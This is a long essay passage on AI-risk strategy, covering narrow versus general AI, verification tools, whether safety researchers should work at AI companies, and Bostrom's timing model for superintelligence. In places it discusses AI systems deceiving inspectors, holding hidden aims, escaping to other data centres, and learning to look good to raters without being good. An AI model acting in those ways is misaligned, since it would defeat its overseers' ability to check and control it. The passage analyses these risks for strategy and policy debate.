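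Aguirre thinks a developer with a fixed budget would probably spend about half on general training and half on a narrower range of tasks. The resulting system would be superhuman in its speciality and close to human at everything else. He presents such a system as a possible form of Tool AI, but a pessimist could reasonably object that near-human general intelligence is most of what makes AI dangerous.

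Developers could also keep dangerous subjects out of a general model. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that a company might prove a model was bounded by showing that it had never seen chemistry data and couldn't work the subject out from the rest. There is some evidence that this can work. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion weights. The model's other abilities did not noticeably suffer, and it still knew little about the subject after 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it.

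But the model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so giving it a search engine would undo part of the protection. A body of facts is also easier to remove than a general skill. Developers can delete papers about viruses from the training data, but they have no separate set of documents to delete for planning or persuasion, because models learn those skills from ordinary text about people pursuing their aims.

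### Will users turn tools into agents?

About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a developer turned it into an agent with Auto-GPT, a program that repeatedly prompted the model for a next step and carried it out. It worked badly because the model kept losing track of its task. As models improved, AI companies began selling agents themselves. Gwern had predicted in 2016 that tools would lose out to agents, because an AI that must wait for a person at every step is slower and less useful than one that carries on alone.

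Aguirre's exemption for passive systems has a serious problem. He admits in a note that greatly increasing one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with deliberately limited planning ability, or models that avoid questions about what to do. But users would pay for a version without those limits, and anyone who could download the weights could try to remove the limits with further training.

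Bengio's Scientist AI has a similar weakness. A user could ask it which action would most probably achieve some aim, carry out the action, report the result and repeat. Even if the system had no goals, it and the user together would behave like an agent. Bengio's design would still remove the danger of an AI with hidden aims of its own, provided that training really did produce a system without goals. Governments would have to control access to the system to deal with the danger of people using it as part of an agent.

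Exempting narrow systems is safer. AlphaFold run in a loop becomes an automatic protein designer, but it still can't deceive an inspector or copy itself to another data centre. However, a general agent can use AlphaFold too. Under MIRI's draft treaty, people could keep running existing general models while laboratories released new narrow ones, and each new tool would add to what the old agents could do. A treaty that allowed both would need some control over who can connect them, at least for tools with dangerous uses.

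Aguirre sees an advantage in combining limited AI components when people stay in charge of the combination. He would join many of them into a larger system whose steps humans can follow, so that only the whole is both general and highly capable. That is a sensible way to build a tool, but the same components would run faster without the humans, so regulators would have to inspect how companies use these systems as well as how they train them.

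### Could narrow tools end the danger?

Yudkowsky's argument against weak pivotal acts also applies to narrow AI. A protein model might design a useful drug, but it can't shut down a rival's data centre. A tool that could stop every careless developer by itself would have to plan around people who resist, so it would no longer be narrow.

Defensive tools don't avoid the problem either. Scher and colleagues expect AI to make possible at least one weapon that is cheap to use and too difficult to defend against, perhaps a biological one. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the better tools for a while. For example, Scher and colleagues think AI will probably be able to attack vital computer systems before anyone has used it to secure them all.

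The best reply is that narrow tools don't have to end the danger alone. States could end it by agreement, and many modest tools could make the agreement work better. Suppose satellite images, chip sales records and informants each have an independent 10% chance a year of exposing a secret AI project. The chance that it stays hidden for five years is

0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21%

If better software for analysing images, records and tips raised each method's chance of catching a cheat to 15%, the chance of evading all fifteen would fall to 0.85¹⁵, or about 9%. That would more than halve a cheat's chance of success, even though no single tool is very impressive. The true gain would probably be smaller, because a careful government would try to defeat all the methods at once, so they wouldn't be fully independent.

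Verification is also a good task for narrow AI because people can often check the results. Aguirre wants AI to help prove mathematically that a program has some property, for example that a human can always shut it down. A simple, trusted program can then check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. This might work well for the software in a tamper-proof camera or a chip that refuses unlicensed training runs. It would help much less with alignment itself, because nobody knows how to state as a theorem that a system has the goals its makers intend.

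For human enhancement, DNA models might predict which edits are harmful, or help scientists work out which chemical marks an engineered cell needs. That could save years of laboratory work. In alignment research, narrow programs can already label parts of a neural network or search for inputs that make it misbehave. But researchers still have to judge whether the whole approach is sound, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people get that judgement wrong.

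So the second claim is plausible only in its modest form, and that form depends on a halt. Without a halt, companies would keep building general AI and would probably reach superintelligence before narrow tools had done much for enhancement or alignment. Narrow tools could in turn make a halt less of a sacrifice and harder to cheat on. They might even make it easier to agree on, because a government that could reliably see what its rival was doing would have less reason to fear being tricked.

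Work on the inspection tools would need to start early. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip security good enough to stop a capable state from cheating unnoticed, though cruder versions could be ready in months. They think adding such mechanisms to existing chips could take only one or two years if inspectors were already tracking the chips. Governments could pay for this work now, before they agree on anything else, and it would be useful under both Plan A and a shutdown.

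## Should a pessimist work inside an AI company?

If governments never agree to a halt, AI companies will build the first systems able to take over. A fairly small number of employees will decide how to test those systems, what to let them do and whom to tell when something goes wrong. Some pessimists want to be among those employees. Others think that taking such a job makes catastrophe more likely, or is wrong even if it doesn't.

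In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. He writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he sees a double-digit chance that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks none of these companies has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try to build it. One reader said the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

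### What only insiders can do

Carlsmith mainly argues that a company with the best models can do some useful things better than outsiders can. It can study dangerous behaviour in its newest systems and publish what it finds. It can also argue for regulation or a pause with the authority of a business that would lose money as a result. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things and that this outweighs its part in speeding up the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

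He adds that a fair comparison would have to include what Anthropic's staff would do if the company didn't exist. He is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple the company. This is a large concession, because many pessimists think the best thing a leading company could do is stop, which would hurt the company more than anything else it could do.

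Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has more specific reasons to do the research. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), adapted from a document for colleagues, he calls most current models pretty well aligned. But he argues that researchers have faced only the easy version of the problem, because people can still read what a model did and judge whether it misbehaved. He still worries most about training AI on long real-world projects, such as running a business, because they reward gaining money and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25%. He wants AI to take over most alignment research eventually, but thinks people must work on the hard parts themselves first, or they won't know what to ask for.

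Some of this work would be difficult anywhere else. Hubinger wants to test models on real records of how a company's own researchers use them, which outsiders don't usually have. Money is another obstacle. In a 2026 online debate about whether safety researchers should quit, one participant said that the most exciting experiments would cost tens of millions of dollars per attempt in rented chips, and asked who else would give 100 research teams $100 million of computing power each. That comes to $10 billion, almost 19 times what Open Philanthropy had put into AI risk by late 2025.

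Employees can also refuse orders. Plan D on Greenblatt's ladder of plans relies on a small team inside a company, and such a team would matter most if managers wanted to skip a test or hide an incident. OpenAI's staff showed how much power employees can have in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He was back within five days. But nearly the whole workforce made that threat, and they weren't asking the company to slow down. A safety team acting alone would have far less power, and less still as AI takes over more of the company's research. One participant in the 2026 debate thought threats to leave would stop having any effect within 3 to 24 months.

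### What an insider helps to build

Joe Rogero of MIRI thinks AI companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (Rogero, 2025), he expects joining them will usually be "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make", and says people who plan to do only safety work misunderstand the companies' priorities. Carlsmith accepts part of this reasoning. He says a new employee should expect, roughly, to strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing, unless their own work pushes the other way.

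*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that Anthropic's early researchers did significant harm by speeding up AI while giving flawed safety reasons for it. Carlsmith agrees that some of them sped it up, and mentions Dario Amodei's work on the early GPT models. A careful company may also find it hard to stay at the frontier, and its influence depends on being there. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* doubts that careful companies will keep up, because laxer ones release models after fewer checks and adopt their own coding tools sooner.

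Safety work can also help to sell a product. One critic in the 2026 debate argued that researchers had fixed only the surface faults of Sydney, the erratic Microsoft chatbot built on an early version of GPT-4, and that commercial progress would have stopped if they had refused. Others replied that the companies would have hired less responsible people instead. In response, the critic pointed to Elon Musk's xAI, which has few safety researchers and has had repeated embarrassments, including a chatbot that called itself MechaHitler. But xAI also entered the market late and without the best model, so its small number of users is weak evidence of what safety staff contribute.

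Having safety staff can also make a company look responsible. One supporter of a halt thought that if all alignment researchers resigned at once, politicians would be much more likely to ask what was wrong. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind doubted this, because companies employ many other people to make models follow instructions, and an official probably couldn't tell their work from alignment research. That is a good reason to doubt that companies would look much worse without safety teams, but a mass resignation would still be hard to ignore.

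A critic of Carlsmith's move said he had overlooked the obvious alternative of opposing the companies and working for a treaty. Carlsmith does support restraint, and in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) he wants governments and companies to "build the brakes", meaning the ability to slow down if the evidence requires it. But he rejects the idea that nearly all pessimists should give up technical work for advocacy, because he thinks a slowdown is useful mostly for the research people do during it.

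His essay gives an example about countries that also works for companies, and it helps compare the two careers. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if the careful side builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the rival winning to the careful side winning lowers the risk by 0.1 points. Shifting one point from a race to mutual restraint lowers it by 0.4 to 0.5 points. On these numbers, someone who joins the careful company to help it win has to shift at least four times as much probability as they would by campaigning for restraint to reduce the risk as much. This calculation leaves out the chance that they make the winner's AI safer, which is the main reason most safety researchers give for joining.

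A company can also slow down alone. It can use whatever lead it has over its rivals to do safety work, or leave the race and publish its research. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so. *A frontier AI company should shut down* proposes that any one company should close now and say publicly that it does not want to build the thing that kills everyone. The post questions the usual reply that someone else would build it anyway. Rivals would presumably hire many of the staff, but a company that gave up hundreds of billions of dollars would be much harder to dismiss than one researcher who resigned.

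### Visible and hidden problems

Wei Dai had wanted more philosophers to work on alignment, but felt inexplicably bad about Carlsmith joining Anthropic. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai tries to explain why. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and officials can see and understand it, which makes them unlikely to release an AI until the problem appears solved. They may well release the AI despite illegible problems, which are obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. Dai argues that solving legible problems therefore brings the release closer and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones.

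Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving a hidden problem, and that leaders will release a superintelligence as soon as a visible problem is out of the way. If the visible problem takes five years, the chance that someone solves the hidden one in time is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If extra safety staff solve the visible problem in three years, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so they make things worse by doing their job well. Dai therefore considers making a hidden problem visible almost as good as solving it.

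The argument depends on leaders waiting to release an AI until its visible problems are solved. One commenter doubted that they would, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the MechaHitler incident. If leaders would release the AI after three years anyway, solving the visible problem removes one danger without making the release any earlier. Anthropic's record supports this doubt, since it is still building more capable models even though its head of alignment science has said publicly that it has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Visible problems have caused some delays, but so far these have been short.

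Dai summarises a different objection from Paul Christiano. Researchers may need to align today's models before they can learn how to align much more capable ones, so work on a visible problem can help solve a hidden one. Dai asks in reply whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Another commenter thought the main problem was that solutions to visible problems often make hidden ones worse, and gave training on human ratings as the main example. Such training could plausibly teach a model to look good to its raters without being good.

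None of this rules out working at an AI company. As one reader pointed out, a person could think about hidden problems and then join Anthropic to explain them to the staff. Dai liked this idea and hoped Carlsmith would do more of it. Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, suggests persuading decision-makers that there are probably important problems they can't see, so that they don't assume AI is safe once the known ones have been fixed. An insider would have more chances than an outsider to tell decision-makers this, if they were willing to listen.

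### Pay, colleagues and judgement

*Selling out to AI companies is bad* argues that nobody should work for these companies. One writer replied without taking a side, but warned that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will change their beliefs. The writer suspected that almost everyone expects to influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone. A single pessimist who joins a company of several thousand people should probably expect to change more than the company does.

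Carlsmith knows about this danger. He published many of his views before he joined, plans to keep talking to people who disagree with Anthropic, and wants to arrange his finances so he could comfortably leave. But he accepted shares. A reader of the same post on LessWrong asked why someone whose job might lead them to conclude that further training was unsafe would want to lose a lot of money by saying so. Carlsmith admits some risk of bad incentives remains. Anthropic's shares rose in November when it delayed a model, so caution doesn't always cost shareholders money, but leaving the AI race almost certainly would.

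People who join anyway can decide in advance what would make them leave. Carlsmith would regard limits on his public writing as a strong reason to leave, though he thinks he is more likely to go for better work elsewhere. One commenter asked him under what conditions Anthropic should drop out of the race. Employees need to answer that question early, because if they wait until the danger is obvious, years of salary, friendships and shares may bias their answer.

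### Should safety researchers quit?

The break-ins of summer 2026 revived an old argument for leaving AI companies. Safety staff prevent small accidents that would frighten people into supporting a pause, so the staff may be delaying the pause. The head of a programme that trains safety researchers disputed this, and admitted a conflict of interest because many of its graduates join AI companies. The head argued that careless companies will have accidents anyway and that the next one might kill people, and added that a pause would need experienced researchers and AI trustworthy enough to help them.

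A member of OpenAI's alignment team distrusted any plan to make things worse now so that they can be better later, because people who try this "usually succeed in the former but not in the latter". That is a good reason not to cause an accident, but a weaker reason to keep helping to prevent accidents. One supporter of leaving pointed out that researchers who choose AI over global health also let people die whom they might have saved, and few people blame them for it. A more practical problem with the argument for leaving is that the incidents of 2026 barely changed American opinion about the pace of AI and led to more talks than limits, so a few more small accidents might not bring a pause much closer.

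Many people who wanted safety researchers to leave also had other reasons, such as slowing the companies down while they still need staff. One participant guessed that the best time to leave was about three months away, but was very unsure and later became less confident that leaving was a good idea. The same person preferred that staff first threaten to leave together, or strike, unless their company did much more to bring about an international deal. A joint threat makes sense because a company can replace people who leave one at a time. A few staff would stay to report wrongdoing.

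Another participant said staff should leave and tell the public why if, for example, their job has become getting good scores on alignment tests while ignoring clear signs of misalignment, or the company covers up a warning shot. Both conditions are specific enough for a new employee to write down on the first day. People who leave can also continue the work elsewhere, as one Anthropic researcher did by moving to METR.

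### Speaking out while employed

Staff can also stay and say publicly that they want everyone to stop, including their own employer. In an earlier online exchange, a supporter of a halt argued that even 12 respected people at one company would make a difference, because colleagues find it harder than politicians do to dismiss them as insincere. Once staff could say it openly, managers might eventually do the same, and officials would notice.

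The DeepMind researcher doubted that more than 50 employees, out of thousands, would agree to say it, and thought an internal memo would do more good than a podcast appearance. Someone who kept making alarming remarks in interviews would probably lose permission to give them, and senior managers might come to see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening. The supporter replied that if a company punished a researcher for a passing remark that the world should stop, the researcher should leave and say why. A former OpenAI and DeepMind employee had once favoured quiet influence but later came to favour speaking out. They remembered being vaguely afraid to speak out while at OpenAI, but in hindsight could often find nothing concrete to fear.

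Rules on what employees may say publicly vary. Carlsmith needs approval only to write about his own work at Anthropic and can otherwise publish what he likes, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. Some pessimists stay quiet for tactical reasons. One commenter on *Safety researchers should take public stance* was about 70% confident that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. But the commenter did not campaign for one in 2025 because there was too little public support, and preferred to prepare for a later push.

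When *Pacing the Frontier* first appeared in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it. It asked only for tools to slow AI, so the signatures don't show how many of those employees want a halt. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said it helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. He wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved.

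Two months later, Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks went further under their own names. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. Marks, who said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In 2023, Leahy and Gabe wanted the companies' safety teams to say that AGI progress should stop and that there was otherwise more than a 10% chance of everyone dying. Hubinger has now stated a risk that high, but his post, as Nolan reports it, did not call for a stop.

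### What departures and dissent have changed

The clearest success by people who left an AI company is narrow. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists published OpenAI's exit terms, the company dropped them and released former employees from such promises. Anthropic has also ended its secret agreements of this kind. These changes made it easier for later critics to speak.

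Other departures had less effect. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had become a lower priority than products. OpenAI broke up the team. Intelligibberish's *AI Safety Researchers Are Fleeing the Labs They Built* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter saying "The world is in peril". Fifteen days later, Anthropic's new scaling policy took effect without the old promise to pause.

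Jacob Coxon's resignation that September got much more attention. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The chief executives' calls for a slower pace followed within days.

Nobody knows how much of this would have happened without Coxon. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying he had become convinced "over the last few months", which would mean he began to change his mind before Coxon left. Other insiders were uneasy too. Hours before Coxon's announcement, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast (Slashdot, *AI Insiders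 Issue New Warnings*, 2026). Coxon probably had more effect on when the chief executives spoke and how many people listened than on what the executives believed.

Staff who stayed have a mixed record as well. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after the break-ins, partly in response to employees' growing concern. Both companies also told the public about the incidents, which outsiders might not have learned about otherwise. But OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

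Outsiders can't tell which of these decisions safety staff changed. When an employee talks a manager out of a reckless release, the company rarely announces it, while a resignation can make the news within hours, so public records probably understate what insiders achieve. Insiders tend to overestimate their influence because they want to believe their work matters, and even they don't know what a replacement would have done. A member of OpenAI's alignment team said that people on every team there had taken the warning shots seriously, but did not expect outsiders to take the team's word for it.

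### Complicity

Some people would think it wrong to take a safety research job at an AI company even if the work really did lower the risk. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered work on them. If George refuses, a more zealous man will take the job and make faster progress. If only the results matter, George should clearly accept. Williams thought it also mattered that George himself would be making the weapons, against his deepest convictions.

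An alignment researcher is in a better position than George, because she is trying to make the product less dangerous. But she may also be helping her employer release it without the consent of the people it endangers. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that anyone who joins Anthropic should face the fact that the company might help cause human extinction. He still has a fairly strong intuition that the work of people he knows in such jobs, including Hubinger, is right in principle as well as in its effects. He infers from this that a job isn't wrong just because the employer is harmful. The inference is reasonable if the intuition is sound, but the intuition may be biased, since people tend to judge their friends kindly.

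Complicity can also be judged by asking what would happen if everyone in the same position made the same choice. Carlsmith considers this for whole companies and doesn't think it obliges Anthropic to shut down, because some of its rivals would race anyway. The question is harder for individual researchers, who tend to reason much more alike. Each can truthfully say that a less careful person would otherwise take the job. If they all act on this, every leading company gets a capable safety team and the race continues with their help. If they all refused, the companies would have to explain why so few people who understood the danger would work for them.

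A person's responsibility also depends on what they do at the company. Someone who studies a model's faults and publishes them contributes less to the danger than someone who certifies that the model is ready for release. Carlsmith wrote his post partly so that nobody would mistake his taking the job for an endorsement of everything Anthropic does. That openness answers the charge of misleading the public, but he would still share some responsibility for what the company builds with his help.

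## How much delay or risk is acceptable, and who may decide?

Two pessimists could agree on every forecast about AI and still want different plans because they value outcomes differently. One may care mainly about people alive today, many of whom would die during a long halt, while the other may care just as much about everyone who might ever live. They may also disagree about whether tyranny would be worse than losing control of AI, and about whose permission anyone needs before building a superintelligence.

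### The living and future generations

About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He explores what follows from a person-affecting view, on which only effects on people who already exist count, without claiming that this view is the whole of ethics.

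In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If a superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, that would rise to about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, and so x < 97%

People could also wait while researchers made the launch safer, but some would die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and λ the rate at which research lowers the risk. People then live longest on average if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

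P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

Above that level, another year of research saves more life than it costs. Below it, the opposite is true.

Suppose the risk starts at 80% and falls by 10% of its current value each year, so that λ = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. The formula gives a launch risk of about 19%, which takes 13.8 years to reach. About 29% of the people alive at the start would die while waiting. Even so, life expectancy would be about 818 years, compared with 280 for an immediate launch and 40 for no launch.

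| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% | Risk at launch after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3% |

In Bostrom's model, if the risk from launching AI starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay is 31.4 years. The paper says 14.3, which a reader who recalculated the figure found to be a misprint. The starting risk affects how long people should wait, but not how much risk they should finally accept, which depends on how fast research reduces the risk. When research is slow, under the model people should launch even with a 69% chance of killing everyone.

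Some of these results depend heavily on the assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait in the 31.4-year case becomes 93 years. The 80% case with faster research changes less, with a best wait of 15.8 years.

Bostrom also considers what happens if safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. In several of these scenarios, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. This plan resembles the surgical pause that some people favoured in 2023. It assumes that developers can safely keep the system while they study it, since they could not control when it was released if it could escape. Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute that assumption.

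### What critics of the model say

The strongest objection is that the model leaves out future generations. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they lowered the risk of extinction. To apply his formula to humanity as a whole, suppose the only drawback of waiting is a 0.1% yearly risk that something other than AI destroys humanity, so that m₀ is 0.001 and m₁ is 0. If research lowers AI risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to just under 1%, which takes about 42 years from a starting risk of 80%. If the other dangers add up to 1% a year, the best wait is about 21 years.

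An earlier timing model, in the 2021 post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, makes a similar contrast. It found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more.

A LessWrong reader of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated the effect of a compromise in which people give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to wait before launch grows from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%, and people can still expect to live about 1,000 years. This is a strong reply to Bostrom because it doesn't require anyone to value future people as highly as themselves.

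Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that the model also leaves out much of what living people want. They may want their children to be happy or the world not to end, even if neither makes their own lives longer or more pleasant. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for elderly parents favours haste. His reply is fair, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue.

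Another reader pointed out that this model treats a 97% risk of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance.

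Bostrom worries that a halt might never end, because each new generation could find its own reasons for delay. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had answered a similar worry from Bostrom in an exchange quoted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*. Bensinger agreed that stopping AI for too long was a real risk, but thought it far smaller than the risk of not stopping it for long enough. MIRI doesn't want a permanent ban either.

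People who put the starting risk at 80% should oppose a launch in 2027 and welcome a deal to delay it by ten years, whether they care only about the living or about everyone. They would disagree later, over whether to extend the delay from 14 years to 42. For people who put the starting risk at 20%, the choice between these views matters now, because the best wait is 8 months if only the living count and about 29 years if everyone does.

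Better medicine could narrow this gap, because people who lived much longer without superintelligence would lose less by waiting for it. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with an 80% starting risk, cutting the ordinary death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year lengthens the best pause from 6.3 years to 18. So anyone who wants a long halt has another reason to support narrow AI for medicine.

### Losing control or living under tyranny

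Some people would accept a higher risk of losing control of AI if it made an authoritarian superintelligence less likely. Whether that makes sense depends on how bad they think each outcome is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a democratic superintelligence that obeys its makers is worth 1, an AI takeover 0, and an authoritarian superintelligence *a*. A race has a 50% chance of ending in takeover, and if it doesn't, a democracy wins 80% of the time. A deal cuts the chance of takeover to 30% but gives up the democracy's lead, so if there is no takeover, each side is equally likely to end up in charge.

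Race: 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2a)

Deal: 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5a)

The deal is better if *a* is above 0.2, so someone who thinks an authoritarian superintelligence would be hardly better than extinction should race. But if the race has a 95% chance of ending in takeover, the deal is better unless *a* is below about −0.9. Authoritarian rule would then have to be worse than takeover by nearly as much as democratic rule would be better than takeover. It matters much less who wins the race if the winner is very unlikely to keep control, which is why deep pessimists say a misaligned superintelligence serves no state.

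Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, said on LessWrong that a Chinese superintelligence would be worse than a democratic one. But he was willing to make concessions on this to improve the odds of alignment, and did not think it was central to his choice of plan. He would not make the same concessions on an AI takeover that left humans alive with their own solar system, which he still called an existential catastrophe. Ryan Greenblatt agreed that the possibility of such a takeover made almost no difference to his own strategy.

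Plan A and a shutdown would both need China's agreement, so fear of China does little to explain why their supporters disagree. That fear matters more for pessimists who put the risk of losing control at 20% or 30%. They could reasonably prefer keeping an American lead to a deal that gave it up, and many officials would agree with them.

A halt could also lead to tyranny. *AI pause will likely backfire*, written for a 2023 debate on pausing AI, claimed that enforcing a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which it counted as an existential catastrophe in itself. A reader of Bostrom's paper replied that governments control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons without making the world totalitarian, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control.

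The comparison works well for inspecting data centres. It is weaker for a ban on research, or for a world where a few chips can train a dangerous model, because inspectors would have to watch far more people. The risk of oppression therefore probably grows with the length of the halt, which gives people who fear tyranny a practical reason to prefer Plan A's decade to a thirty-year shutdown, or to favour dismantling the chip factories so that inspectors have less to watch.

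But Plan A ends with a superintelligence, which could make a tyranny last much longer. Another participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected a dictatorship without superintelligence to collapse sooner or later, as earlier ones have. A dictatorship with an obedient superintelligence might never need its citizens' cooperation. A third reader feared that powerful people would align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude, a fate this reader thought worse than extinction. Others doubted this because rulers whose machines did everything better would have no economic use for servants. But such rulers might still want to dominate people.

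Anyone who takes this fear seriously has less reason to join a company's alignment team. Technical work that makes AI obedient lowers the risk of AI takeover, but it doesn't determine whom the AI obeys. They might instead prioritize rules about who may control a superintelligence over alignment research, or support a halt until those rules exist.

### Consent

Surgery normally requires the patient's consent, but Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss who would consent to a superintelligence. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this omission shockingly elitist. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, which even he finds somewhat excessive, but he thinks it reasonable to ask for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. The Superintelligence Statement similarly demanded public support. Bostrom told another critic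 that one can work out the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it.

AI companies have endorsed a weaker version of the idea. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote, in a statement reposted by *AI systems + Democracy Maps* (2023), that the public in every country should "democratically decide" what limits and default behaviour AI systems have, though they didn't yet know how to arrange this. They also thought that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult, so they offered the public a say in how AI systems behave but not in whether companies build superintelligence.

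Opponents of the stronger demand think popular votes are a poor way to settle such questions, because majorities can oppose changes that later prove good and can impose their tastes on everyone else. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley complains that residents impose their tastes when they control everything that gets built in their town. Masley thinks collective deliberation works well for specific government decisions but shouldn't reach far into everyday life.

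That is a good argument against voting on which chatbots people may use. It is much weaker against a vote on superintelligence, because a failed launch could kill everybody, whereas a neighbour's ugly house doesn't endanger anyone. Voters who wrongly refuse can also change their minds later, which may be impossible after a wrong approval. But refusal also does irreversible harm. At the current rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, and a working superintelligence might have saved many of them.

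Majority consent isn't much like a patient's consent, because the majority would be deciding for people with different interests, who can reasonably prefer different launch dates. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 80% and falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live does best to wait 4.8 years and accept a 48% risk. Someone with 60 years left does best to wait about 17 years, until the risk is 13%.

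Researchers could fairly easily find out how much delay or risk people would accept. A random sample of 10,000 people would give a margin of error of about one percentage point, if researchers could reach every country. Ensuring that people's consent was informed would be much harder, since experts disagree about the risk and AI companies hold much of the evidence. A citizens' assembly could question experts for several weeks and publish its reasons, but governments would still have to decide how much weight to give its answer.

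For now, the pessimists who reject the demand for public consent are mostly those who would accept a unilateral launch or a private group's use of force. Supporters of a halt and supporters of Plan A can both accept the demand. Polls show that most Americans think AI is moving too fast, which suggests that the public would probably refuse consent today. The harder case would come near the end of a halt. If the best researchers were confident that they had solved alignment but most people still said no, MIRI would have to choose between public legitimacy and an eventual superintelligence, both of which it wants.

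### Could AI successors have value of their own?

Some people hope that if AIs replaced humanity, the AIs might have lives worth living. This is no consolation on Bostrom's person-affecting view, because those AIs don't exist yet and so count no more than unborn humans do. It would console only people who care about future beings whether or not they are human.

Even for people who see value in a future run by AI successors, the best wait may not be much shorter. In the case where humanity as a whole should wait 42 years, suppose the successors' future would be half as valuable as one that humans controlled. A takeover would then destroy half as much value, so people could accept twice the risk. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, it would reach that level only about 6.6 years sooner, after roughly 36 years. If the successors' future would be 90% as valuable, the best wait would still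 be about 20 years.

A person would therefore need great confidence in AI successors to favour a race, and nobody has good grounds for that confidence. An AI could be extremely capable and feel nothing, or could fill the universe with things that no human would recognise as good. If AI successors can have value, it also matters a great deal which ones people create, and that is a reason to take more time. One reader of Bostrom's paper argued that people who can't give AI human values should still try to make it cooperative, for the sake of any other civilisations it might meet.

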